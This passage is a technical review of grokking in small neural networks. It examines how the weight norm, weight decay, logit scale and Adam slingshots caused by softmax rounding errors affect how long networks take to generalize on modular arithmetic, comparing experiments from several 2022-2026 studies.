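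The growth with *p* comes from both more weights and larger weights. Going from *p* = 29 to *p* = 97 raises the number of weights in the three matrices from about 77,000 to 103,000 and the typical weight at grokking from 0.15 to 0.21. This network seems to need larger weights for larger tables.

Across architectures the agreement is looser. Truong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Manir and Rupa, who measured the typical weight at grokking in five models of width 512. The mean was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, or 14.5% of the mean. Networks with ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grokked at identical norms even though their delays differed by a factor of 6.9. With one run per configuration, the variation could come from the architectures or from chance. The typical weight in Truong and colleagues' own *p* = 59 network was 0.18, about eight times larger, so neither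 value applies to the other setup.

The task also matters. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on only a few of the input bits, Truong and colleagues found that the norm at grokking changed by only about 3% over a fourfold range of learning rates but varied with the amount of training data.

### How long the descent takes

If gradients are negligible after memorization, weight decay alone sets how long the descent takes. Let $N_{\rm mem}$ be the norm at the memorization step and $N_{\rm post}$ the norm after grokking. Each step multiplies the norm by 1 − ηλ, so after *t* steps

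$$N_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,N_{\rm mem}.$$

Setting $N_t = N_{\rm post}$, taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-\eta\lambda) \approx -\eta\lambda$ gives

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{N_{\rm mem}}{N_{\rm post}}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone halves the norm in 693 steps at decay 1 and in ten times as many at decay 0.1. The norm takes as long to fall from 100 to 50 as from 50 to 25, so a network that memorizes at twice the norm needs only 693 extra steps at decay 1 to reach the same norm.

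Liu and colleagues derived this formula in 2022 and tested how it depends on weight decay. In the modular addition transformer, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay across roughly two orders of magnitude. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same relation held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1, but networks with very weak decay generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

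*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turned the formula into upper and lower bounds on the delay and compared it with 293 training runs, of which 258 were on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. The paper appeared in March, and the MLP study of the norm at grokking followed in June. Both are preprints from the same group in Hanoi and share three authors, so neither is an independent check on the other.

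Their law uses the squared norm:

$$T_{\rm grok} - T_{\rm mem} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\rm eff}}\,\ln\frac{N_{\rm mem}^2}{N_{\rm post}^2}\right),$$

where $T_{\rm mem}$ and $T_{\rm grok}$ are the memorization and grokking steps, Θ means "up to a constant factor", and $\gamma_{\rm eff}$ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. In ten runs they fitted a rate of about 0.0014 per step. They compare it with ηλ = 0.001 and conclude that Adam speeds up the shrinkage by about 40%. But decay multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)², so decay alone would shrink it at a rate of about 0.002. The fitted rate is slower than that, which suggests that gradients were holding the weights up.

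The weight decay experiments are the strongest support for the law. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with ten runs per setting and a grokking threshold of 99%. The table compares the measured delay with the time decay alone would need, computed from the two norms with no fitted constant. The measured delays are approximate because they are back-calculated from the normalized delays the group lists.

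| Decay λ | Norm at memorization | Norm after grokking | Steps needed by decay alone | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 | 44 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 101 | 31 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 24 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 51 | 16 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Decay alone predicts the delay to within about 25% over a tenfold range. The group's own test, a straight-line fit of the grokking step against 1/λ, gave an R² of 0.97. However, the delay calculation uses the norm after grokking, which is known only once the network has generalized and which falls from 44 to 16 as decay increases.

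At decay 0.01, none of the ten runs grokked within 15,000 steps, and the group classifies this setting as a regime without grokking. But decay alone would need about 100,000 steps to reduce those networks' norm to 44, so the runs may have ended too early. Under strong decay, only three of ten runs grokked at decay 2, after more than 40,000 steps on average, and none did at decay 5. With stochastic gradient descent at decay 1, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had memorized anything, so there was no starting norm to use in the law.

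The learning-rate fit is weaker than its R² of 0.92 suggests. Cutting the learning rate 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, raised the average grokking step about 120-fold, from 840 to about 100,000. The two slowest settings dominate a straight-line fit to such data. The fitted line predicts a negative grokking step at a learning rate of 0.002.

The group trained networks at seven moduli and found a correlation of 0.91 between the measured delay and the delay predicted from the norm ratio. From *p* = 53 to *p* = 127, the predicted delay fell from about 1,680 steps to 1,000, while the measured delay fell further, from 2,086 to 585. Multiplication modulo 97 had a delay about 3.5 times as long as addition's, which the group attributes to the larger norm at memorization. But the logarithm of the squared-norm ratio was only about a fifth larger (3.2 versus 2.6), so most of the extra delay has some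 other cause.

The group also proposes using the law to forecast grokking. They fit the norm curve over the 100 steps after memorization, estimate the final norm from that fit, and predict the delay. Over 60 runs that differed only in their random seed, the average error was 34.6%, and the predicted delay was too long in 57 of them. The actual delays varied by about 19% between seeds, so the average delay of earlier runs would have been a better predictor at that setting, and the forecast is useful mainly when no earlier runs exist.

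The formula also has no separate term for the amount of training data. The main run of Nanda and colleagues used the same learning rate and decay as the last row of the table, but trained on 30% of the sums instead of half. It spent about 8,000 epochs in circuit formation, during which decay alone would have shrunk the weights about 3,000-fold. Gradients must have offset the decay for most of that phase, so the time decay needs to shrink the weights cannot explain the delay. The theorem also requires the norm to fall for any delay to occur under weight decay, so it does not cover the runs in which networks grok while their norm rises.

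## Testing whether the weight norm controls the delay

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Manir and Rupa concluded from runs with an unconstrained weight norm that a network can reach the generalizing solution only when the norm is below a threshold. If so, a network whose norm stays above the threshold should never grok. Truong and colleagues tested this by holding the norm fixed.

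### The norm clamp

They used their MLP on addition modulo 59, with 40% of the sums for training and a weight decay of 1. The procedure, called a norm clamp, has four steps:

1. Train the network freely and record its total norm when test accuracy reaches 90%. This reference norm, $\lVert W\rVert_c$, was 54.6.
2. Start again from the same random seed, so that the starting weights and the split into training and test sums are identical.
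3. Once the network has memorized its training set, multiply all three weight matrices by a common factor after every optimizer step, so that the total norm equals a chosen multiple ρ of the reference norm. Leave Adam's running averages alone.
4. Repeat with 16 seeds for each ρ, and give each run 30,000 steps.

The rescaling in step 3 is

$$W \leftarrow \frac{\rho\,\lVert W\rVert_c}{\lVert W\rVert}\,W.$$

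The clamped and free runs are identical until the clamp starts, so any later difference comes from the clamp. The clamp also makes weight decay almost irrelevant, because the rescaling cancels it and leaves just enough shrinkage to offset the growth from Adam's updates.

The table gives the median grokking step at four learning rates. The last column is the time at the lowest learning rate divided by the time at the highest.

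| Multiple ρ | Norm | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.002 | Rate 0.004 | Rate 0.008 | Slowest / fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 | 2.5 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 | 3.2 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 | 1.7 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 | 1.7 |

Networks grokked at all four norms, so there is no threshold within this range. But a higher norm made them grok much later. At a learning rate of 0.001, raising the norm by 53% lengthened the delay about 19-fold.

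### The exponential law and its limits

Truong and colleagues describe the delay with an exponential law,

$$T_{\rm grok} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}.$$

The exponent α can be checked from the table. Between ρ = 0.85 and ρ = 1.15, the grokking step grows from 1,492 to 13,426, a factor of 9.0. Dividing the natural logarithm of 9.0, which is 2.2, by the change in ρ, 0.30, gives 7.3. A finer sweep over nine norms from 0.85 to 1.25 gave 7.64. With an exponent of 7.5, a 10% higher norm roughly doubles the time to grok.

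The law overestimates the delay at ρ = 1.30. From the delay of 13,426 steps at ρ = 1.15, it predicts about 41,000 steps, but the measured median was 27,925. A few seeds had not grokked when the runs ended, so the true median may be a little higher. However, the delay in a rerun with a limit of 160,000 steps was still about 30% below the prediction. For *p* = 41, the measured delay at ρ = 1.30 was 39,000 steps, compared with a predicted 100,000.

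Truong and colleagues fitted the exponent at four moduli and got 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07 for *p* = 41, 53, 59 and 71. They treat these as one shared value because the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the steady decline looks real. Truong's solo follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), fitted the same law to larger moduli. Its slopes, converted to the same units, are 7.6 at *p* = 59 and 6.2 at *p* = 97.

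Numerical precision also affects the results at high norms. Truong repeated two of the *p* = 59 settings in 64-bit arithmetic. At ρ = 1.15 the networks grokked at about the same time in both formats (12,750 steps in 32-bit and 12,160 in 64-bit). At ρ = 1.25 the 32-bit networks grokked at about 25,400 steps, but the 64-bit networks had not grokked after 60,000. The 32-bit runs showed softmax collapse on 31% of training examples. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, collapses when rounding makes the correct answer's probability exactly 1 and the gradient exactly 0. Rounding errors seem to have sped up grokking here, so the exponential law is only reliable up to about ρ = 1.15.

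The 64-bit result also leaves open whether a high norm delays grokking or prevents it. A run that stops too early can't distinguish the two. At a learning rate of 0.001, no network at ρ = 1.30 grokked before step 20,000, and the group had earlier taken a 20,000-step experiment to show prevention. With 4,077 steps at the reference norm and an exponent of 7.5, the predicted grokking step exceeds 20,000 above about ρ = 1.21, so a 20,000-step run would make any higher norm appear to prevent grokking. Showing that a norm prevents grokking therefore requires runs much longer than the delay predicted from lower norms.

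A norm can also be too low for a network to grok. With *p* = 31, networks clamped at ρ = 0.85 (a norm of 34) memorized the training set but did not grok, and their test accuracy rose only slowly.

### Why a single rescaling has little effect

Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights once, after memorization, and then let training continue freely. The median grokking step changed by only a factor of 1.2 across multiples from 0.70 to 1.30. When they held the norm fixed instead, the median step changed by a factor of 7.3 across the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15.

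This follows from the balance between gradients and decay. If the gradients' push stays the same, any gap between the norm and its balance point shrinks by ηλ, or 0.1%, per step. An excess of 30% falls to 11% after 1,000 steps and to 4% after 2,000, long before the network normally groks, around step 4,000. A norm that starts too low recovers in the same way, because the gradients then outweigh the decay. This is why starting with small weights did not make the MLP grok sooner.

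Changing only the starting weight norm is a weak test of whether the norm affects the delay, because the optimizer may undo the change before it has any effect.

Rescaling at every step might itself disturb training, whatever the norm. Truong checked this by training a network to step 800, saving its full state, and continuing from that state in four ways. At *p* = 59, the median number of further steps to grok was:

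- 1,525 with the norm clamped 13% below its value at step 800
- 4,225 in free training
- 7,200 with the norm clamped at its value at step 800
- 24,162 with the norm clamped 15% above that value

The last two runs use the same rescaling and differ only in the norm at which the weights are held, yet one took 3.4 times as long, so the rescaling itself doesn't explain the delay. The free run was faster than the run held at the same starting norm because the free run's norm kept falling.

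The clamp might also imitate a different weight decay setting. Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks with decay between 1 and 8 and compared their norms and grokking steps with those of the clamped runs. The runs clamped below the reference norm matched the unclamped runs, so stronger decay would have given the same speed-up. Weaker decay can reach at least part of the range above the reference norm, since their unclamped runs at decay 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15. This contradicts their argument that the slow runs above the reference norm are different because no decay setting reaches those norms. On sparse parity, they found that clamping the norm high gave the same result as weak decay.

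### The effective learning rate as a rival explanation

Lyle and colleagues attribute the timing of grokking to the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. If they are right, raising the learning rate should undo the effect of a higher norm.

In the clamp experiments, changes in the effective learning rate mostly did not explain the norm's effect on the delay. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the time to grok by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 cuts the effective learning rate by only about a third. Judging by the effect of the learning rate at the reference norm, that cut should have lengthened the delay about 1.3-fold, but the delay grew 19-fold. In the table, the network with a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.002 had a higher effective learning rate than the one with a norm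 of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001, but it took 23,168 steps to grok instead of 1,492.

Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer without LayerNorm for a million steps on 20% of the sums modulo 117. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, once with the weight norm free to change and once with periodic rescaling that kept it near its starting value. The rescaled networks generalized quickly with every seed, while the free ones did so consistently only under strong decay. Generalization therefore did not require a falling norm.

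In a network with normalization and a constant weight norm, raising the learning rate to 0.01 triggered grokking even after several hundred thousand steps at a lower rate, but raising it to 0.001 did not. Because the norm stayed constant, it cannot explain why grokking began.

The two sets of results are compatible because the effective learning rate fully describes the effect of the norm only when the scale of the weights does not change the network's output. Truong and colleagues' MLP has no normalization, so a higher norm also makes its logits larger.

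### The norm or the size of the logits

Clamping the weight norm also changes the size of the logits, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The MLP multiplies three weight matrices, with a GELU in between, so raising every weight by 15% raises the logits by up to 1.15³, or about 1.5 times. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from an example shrinks as the probability on the wrong answers falls. With one wrong answer, raising the correct answer's logit lead from 10 to 15 reduces that probability from 0.005% to 0.00003%.

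To separate the two, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, called the temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so it changes the logits that enter the loss without changing the weight norm. This table gives the results for *p* = 59 as medians over 12 seeds. The logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after division by the temperature, measured when the network groks.

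| Multiple ρ | Temperature | Logit scale | Grokking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

All the rows after the first have the same norm, but their grokking steps range from 3,450 to 12,600. Restoring the logit scale to its value in the first row removed 83% of the delay that the higher norm had added, and 89% at *p* = 97. The memorization step stayed between 175 and 200 at *p* = 59, so the temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

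Truong also tried twelve combinations of norm and temperature at each modulus. The logit scale alone accounted for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking step, and the norm added another 1–2%. For example, at a logit scale of 19.6, networks at the reference norm grokked at step 2,125 and those with a norm 10% higher at step 2,475. Truong measured the logit scale in this comparison at the moment of grokking, so it is also an outcome of training. The temperature experiment is stronger evidence because Truong set the temperature directly.

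Two results limit the explanation that a higher norm delays grokking by enlarging the logits. With squared-error loss, raising the norm by 15% still made the delay 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. Larger logits cannot be the reason there, because the targets keep the outputs near a fixed size, and Truong did not identify the cause. In a transformer without LayerNorm, the higher norm raised the grokking step from 1,238 to 16,112, and a temperature of 1.7 brought it down to 3,462. But the logit scale was higher in the fast run at the reference norm (208) than in the slow run at the higher norm (165). Truong considers these measurements noisy, and they do not confirm that the logit scale explains the delay in transformers.

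The total norm also leaves out how the weights are distributed across layers. Truong kept the MLP's total norm at 54.5 and moved some of it between the embedding and the output layer. The grokking step ranged from 1,825 to 4,012, though three of the twelve seeds at the fastest setting did not grok within the step limit.

### LayerNorm and the attention model

LayerNorm cancels the scale of the weights before it, so clamping those weights should have less effect on the delay. Truong and colleagues clamped one group of weights at a time in their one-layer attention model with LayerNorm. Even clamping the unembedding, whose scale still affects the logits, lengthened the delay by at most about a factor of two.

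They then removed LayerNorm. The reference norm was about 37, and the effect of the clamp was stronger than in the MLP:

| Multiple ρ | Norm | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 31.4 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 36.9 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 42.4 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 44.3 | 99,920 |

The grokking step grows 103-fold from 0.85 to 1.15. Dividing the natural logarithm of 103 by 0.30 gives an exponent of about 15.4, roughly twice the MLP's. At 1.20 the delay was 64% of what the exponential predicts. With a limit of 30,000 steps, the runs at 1.15 would again have looked as if grokking had been prevented.

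The exponent may be steeper because the longest path through this model multiplies six weight matrices, twice as many as in the MLP, so its logits can grow faster with the norm. Truong's noisy logit measurements in a transformer do not support this conjecture.

Weight scale can still matter in a network with LayerNorm. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their transformer and kept the weight norm constant, the network failed to generalize. They attribute this to LayerNorm making the inputs to the attention layer much larger, which pushed the attention weights close to all-or-nothing values that are hard to train. A network can correct this by shrinking its query and key matrices, but not if its norm is fixed. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters (the gains in the LayerNorm formula) restored generalization. Weight-norm calculations usually leave these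 parameters out.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Several experiments found grokking without a falling norm. Runs without weight decay by Power and colleagues and by Thilak and colleagues suggest that a network can generalize while its weights grow, and slingshots are one way this happens. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) reports grokking on MNIST and on IMDb film reviews at norms outside the expected range. Some of this grokking occurred without weight decay and with a rising norm, and Golechha concluded that the norm accompanies grokking but does not cause it.

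In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. They trained an MLP on 40% of the sums modulo 97 with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute weights, which favours sparse matrices, or the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank ones. Both penalties produced grokking, and weaker penalties produced longer delays. With the sparsity penalty, the Euclidean norm of the weights kept rising after memorization while the network generalized.

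The norm can rise under a penalty on the absolute sum of the weights because the penalty can favour a few large weights over many small ones. A hundred weights of 0.1 have an absolute sum of 10 and a norm of 1. Four weights of 2, with the rest at zero, have a smaller absolute sum of 8 but a larger norm of 4.

Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, for small penalties, training under gradient descent has two phases. The network first fits its data while staying near its starting weights, and the penalty then pulls it towards a solution with the favoured property. The second phase takes a number of steps proportional to

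$$\frac{1}{\eta\,\beta},$$

where η is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. The weight decay formula has the same dependence on ηλ. What matters for the delay in this theory is how quickly training reduces whatever the penalty measures, which need not be the norm.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained a transformer on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. A second transformer then learned the same operation modulo 107 by imitating the first one's output probabilities, a method called distillation. With 30% of the data and no weight decay, the second transformer generalized quickly while its weight norm rose throughout. With 20% of the data, networks trained normally did not grok within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay, but distilled networks generalized.

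This shows that a small norm isn't necessary for generalization. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the first network's outputs contain information that the training labels do not. Without distillation, networks trained on 30% of the data with Adam and no weight decay did not grok in 15,000 steps, but that limit is short compared with the 100,000 or more steps that Power and colleagues needed without weight decay.

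Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether a smaller weight norm alone is enough to remove the delay. They trained an MLP on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, removed its smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. When they trained this sparse network again, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. They also trained the full network with its starting weights scaled down to the same norm, and it generalized much later than the sparse one.

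The sparse network's advantage therefore did not come from a small starting norm. But Minegishi and colleagues matched only the starting norm, and Truong and colleagues' results suggest that training soon undoes changes to it. Minegishi and colleagues also chose which weights to keep using a network that had already generalized, so that choice may have carried over part of the solution.

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a memorizing network and trained only which weights to remove, keeping the values of the others fixed. Test accuracy reached 92% by epoch 2,000, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 100% by epoch 1,400. Removing weights also lowers the norm, so this experiment does not separate the effect of the network's structure from that of its norm either.

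### When the norm is informative

The weight norm is most informative when comparing runs of the same network, without normalization, trained with cross-entropy and ordinary weight decay. In Truong and colleagues' MLP, a run whose norm stays 15% above another's after memorization should take about three times as long to grok. In their attention model, the same difference would mean an elevenfold delay, so the relationship between norm and delay has to be measured for each architecture. It also applies only when the difference persists, which takes several checkpoints to establish.

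In a network with LayerNorm, the normalization gains are worth tracking alongside the unembedding norm. The logit scale is worth recording with or without LayerNorm, because computing it requires only a checkpoint and the training inputs, and under cross-entropy it predicted the delay in the MLP better than the weight norm did.

When a network is trained with a sparsity or low-rank penalty, with distillation, or without weight decay, a rising weight norm does not mean that it will fail to generalize. Under a penalty, the quantity to track is the one the penalty reduces, such as the sum of absolute weights or the nuclear norm.

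## Recognizing slingshots in training with Adam

When a network trains without weight decay, the norm of its last layer can rise in steps instead of peaking and falling. Each step is a slingshot, in which the norm grows quickly, the training loss spikes, and the norm levels off. Thilak and colleagues found that grokking without weight decay almost always began at a slingshot, so the steps seemed to be a sign of generalization. Experiments in 2026 traced most slingshots to rounding errors in the loss.

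### The cycle

The main example of Thilak and colleagues was a two-layer transformer of width 128, with about 450,000 weights, which learned division modulo 97. They trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay. As mentioned earlier, validation accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. Once training accuracy was perfect, the last layer went through repeated cycles:

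1. The norm grows rapidly and the training loss stays low. The features, which are the activations that the last layer reads, hardly change.
2. The network gets some training examples wrong again. The training loss spikes, and the features change quickly.
3. The norm levels off while the loss fluctuates and the features keep changing.

Validation accuracy usually jumps at the switch from growth to plateau.

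The output layer's norm grows because larger weights produce larger logits, which keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after memorization. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that late updates to the output layer pointed largely in the same direction as its weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. Such updates mostly scale the matrix up without changing its direction.

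Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots on 18 algorithmic datasets and in vision transformers, convolutional networks and MLPs trained on CIFAR-10. A network of six linear layers also had them. The optimizer mattered more than the architecture. Adam and its close relatives produced slingshots, but Adagrad and stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, did not. On the division task, stochastic gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor generalization in 1.5 million steps.

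### The epsilon sweep and the curvature explanation

Thilak and colleagues suspected curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. If the loss bends sharply, a long step overshoots the minimum. They analysed a simplified optimizer that divides each gradient by its own size plus epsilon, and proved that it converges on a bowl-shaped loss if the largest curvature is below

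$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\eta}.$$

At a learning rate η of 0.001, this limit is 0.00002 for an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 for an epsilon of 10⁻⁵. For plain gradient descent, the limit is 2/η, or 2,000.

A single weight *x* with a loss of ½ · 0.01 · *x*² has a curvature of 0.01. Close to the minimum, the gradient 0.01*x* is much smaller than epsilon, so Adam's step is about η · 0.01*x*/ε. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and an epsilon of 10⁻⁵, the step equals *x*, and the weight lands on the minimum. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, the step is 1,000*x*, and the weight lands 999 times as far away on the other side. The overshoot grows until the steps approach the learning rate, which is the most Adam can move a weight in one step.

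A larger epsilon should therefore remove the slingshots, and it did. On the division task, smaller values of epsilon gave more slingshot cycles and earlier grokking. Every network that grokked had slingshots. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and had not generalized after 500,000 steps.

The sweep does not show that slingshots cause generalization, because epsilon also affects how fast a network learns from small gradients. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, raising epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes Adam's step about 500 times smaller. Prieto and colleagues found that a large epsilon could stop learning altogether in some runs.

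Thilak and colleagues also measured the curvature along each update on four arithmetic tasks. It peaked briefly whenever the norm levelled off. This fits their hypothesis, but a spike in the loss also raises the curvature, so the timing does not show which came first. In their 2024 journal version, *The Slingshot Effect*, they still called for a new theoretical analysis.

### How rounding removes a gradient

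Prieto and colleagues named softmax collapse, the rounding error that also appeared in Truong's 32-bit runs at high norms. It sets in when the correct logit is far above the others. Let *M* be the lead of the correct logit $z_y$ over all the wrong ones combined:

$$M = z_y - \ln \sum_{k\neq y} e^{z_k}, \qquad p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}.$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct answer. This margin is stricter than the correct logit's lead over the largest wrong logit. With 97 possible outputs and 96 equal wrong logits, the correct logit must exceed each wrong one by *M* + ln 96, or about *M* + 4.6, to give a margin of *M*.

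The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, and with respect to each wrong logit it is the probability of that answer. In exact arithmetic these gradients sum to zero. But a computer has to add the tiny number $e^{-M}$ to 1.

A 32-bit number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. An addition smaller than half that gap, 2⁻²⁴, rounds back to 1. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold from this:

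$$e^{-M} < 2^{-24} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M > 24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6.$$

Beyond this margin, the computed loss and the gradient on the correct logit are exactly zero. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so the threshold is 53 ln 2 ≈ 36.7. The 16-bit format bf16, common in large training runs, has 8 significant bits, so its threshold is only about 5.5.

The gradients on the wrong logits don't round to zero, because the computer never adds them to 1 and floating-point numbers are very closely spaced near zero. Take the logits 9, −9 and −9, with the first one correct. The margin is 18 − ln 2 = 17.3. The exact gradients are −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct logit and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong one. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct logit's gradient becomes 0 and the other two stay the same, so the gradients no longer sum to zero.

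Softmax collapse can stall grokking even without slingshots. Prieto and colleagues trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and counted the collapsed examples. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened sooner in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic and with less training data. With 40% of the sums for training, collapse began before test accuracy had risen at all. When they manually blocked the gradients on the correct logits of a generalizing network from epoch 6,000, it stopped generalizing.

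### From a missing gradient to a loss spike

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, and Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, both trace slingshots to this error. The account has five steps:

1. After memorization, the margins grow until nearly every training example is past the threshold.
2. The gradients on the correct logits become exactly zero, and only the tiny gradients on the wrong logits remain.
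3. Adam's running average of squared gradients, *v*, decays towards zero.
4. A few examples slip back below the threshold, and their gradients on the correct logits suddenly return.
5. Adam divides these gradients by a very small number, so many weights move at once. The loss spikes, *v* recovers, and the cycle starts again.

Liu, Cao and colleagues estimated the step at a spike. Before it, the average gradient was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the returning gradient was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam's two averages become

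$$m = 0.9 \times 3\times10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 1.2\times10^{-7} \approx 1.5\times10^{-8},$$

$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{0.95 \times (3\times10^{-9})^2 + 0.05 \times (1.2\times10^{-7})^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-8}.$$

With an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ added to √*v*, Adam's step is about 0.0004. The measured updates in the last layer were around 0.00001 before a spike and clustered sharply at ±0.0004 during it. With an epsilon of 10⁻⁵, the same gradients would give a step of 0.0000015, so the rounding account also explains why a larger epsilon removes slingshots.

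The cause of step 4 depends on whether training uses weight decay. With weight decay, the shrinking weights reduce the margins. Without it, Liu, Cao and colleagues attribute the step to gradients that no longer sum to zero. Each row of the last layer produces one logit, and its gradient is the gradient on that logit times the feature vector. In exact arithmetic these row gradients sum to zero, so the average row never moves. After collapse, every example pushes the average row away from that example's features. The average feature then moves away from the average row, and the two movements reinforce each other.

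Under plain gradient descent both grow by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\eta\,\delta}{\sqrt{K}}$$

per step, where *K* is the number of classes and δ the total probability on wrong answers. The two point in opposite directions, so all the logits drift downward together. Eventually the features spread out so much that some examples fall back below the threshold.

With η = 0.001, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ and *K* = 97, this growth would take about 200 billion steps to multiply the averages by *e*. But Adam can raise the effective learning rate to as much as η/ε, which is 100,000 here, and that cuts the time to about 2,000 steps. This would explain why stochastic gradient descent does not produce slingshots. It would also explain why Adagrad does not, because Adagrad divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, which never shrinks, so its effective learning rate cannot rise.

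Slingshots may not require the decaying average, however, and a small epsilon can be enough. On a synthetic dataset, Thilak and colleagues still saw them with β₁ and β₂ both set to zero, which leaves Adam with no memory of past gradients. The step is then η*g*/(|*g*| + ε), so a gradient that grows back to ten times epsilon still moves the weight by 91% of the learning rate.

### What happens when the rounding error is removed

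According to Prieto and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues had already found that slingshots can disappear in 64-bit arithmetic. Liu, Cao and colleagues narrowed this down by keeping the weights in 32-bit numbers and computing only the loss in 64-bit. The spikes disappeared. They also tried other changes, all without weight decay:

- Subtracting the mean from each example's logit gradients, so that they summed to zero again, removed the spikes.
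- Batch normalization, which subtracts the average feature over a batch, removed them when placed directly before the last layer but not when placed only inside the convolutional layers. LayerNorm before the last layer made them start sooner.
- Keeping the smallest logit within 100 of the largest, which rules out errors from numbers too small to represent, did not remove them.
- Switching to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss reached zero produced a spike at about the same epoch as Adam. Training then diverged.

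The last result suggests that slingshots require very large effective steps but not an adaptive optimizer. Spikes occurred in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs with four of the architectures, but not with ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections. In ResNet18, the probability on wrong answers kept falling too quickly for the feedback to build up.

Barron and colleagues corrected the loss itself. The gradient on the correct logit can be written in two ways that are equal in exact arithmetic:

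$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-M}}{1+e^{-M}}.$$

Standard code uses the left side, which rounds to zero past the threshold. The right side keeps $e^{-M}$ in the numerator and stays accurate for margins up to about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic.

They compared the two versions on a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, trained on half of the sums modulo 31 with weight decay 1 and an epsilon of 10⁻⁸. The table gives average test accuracy and margin after 10,000 epochs.

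| Number format for the loss | Threshold | Accuracy, standard | Margin, standard | Accuracy, corrected | Margin, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 5.5 | 93.3% | 5.1 | 100.0% | 17.9 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 94.3% | 13.0 | 100.0% | 17.9 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 100.0% | 17.9 | 100.0% | 17.9 |

The spikes disappeared with the corrected loss, and the network grokked faster on all five seeds in 32-bit arithmetic. Final accuracy rose by only about six points, and the standard deviation across the 32-bit standard runs was 5.4 points. Grokking under weight decay therefore doesn't need slingshots, and in these runs they slowed it down.

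The corrected margins all settled at 17.9 because weight decay eventually balances Adam's step. After memorization the gradients shrink in proportion to $e^{-M}$, and once they fall to the scale of epsilon, Adam's steps shrink too. The margin then stops growing at about

$$M \approx \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

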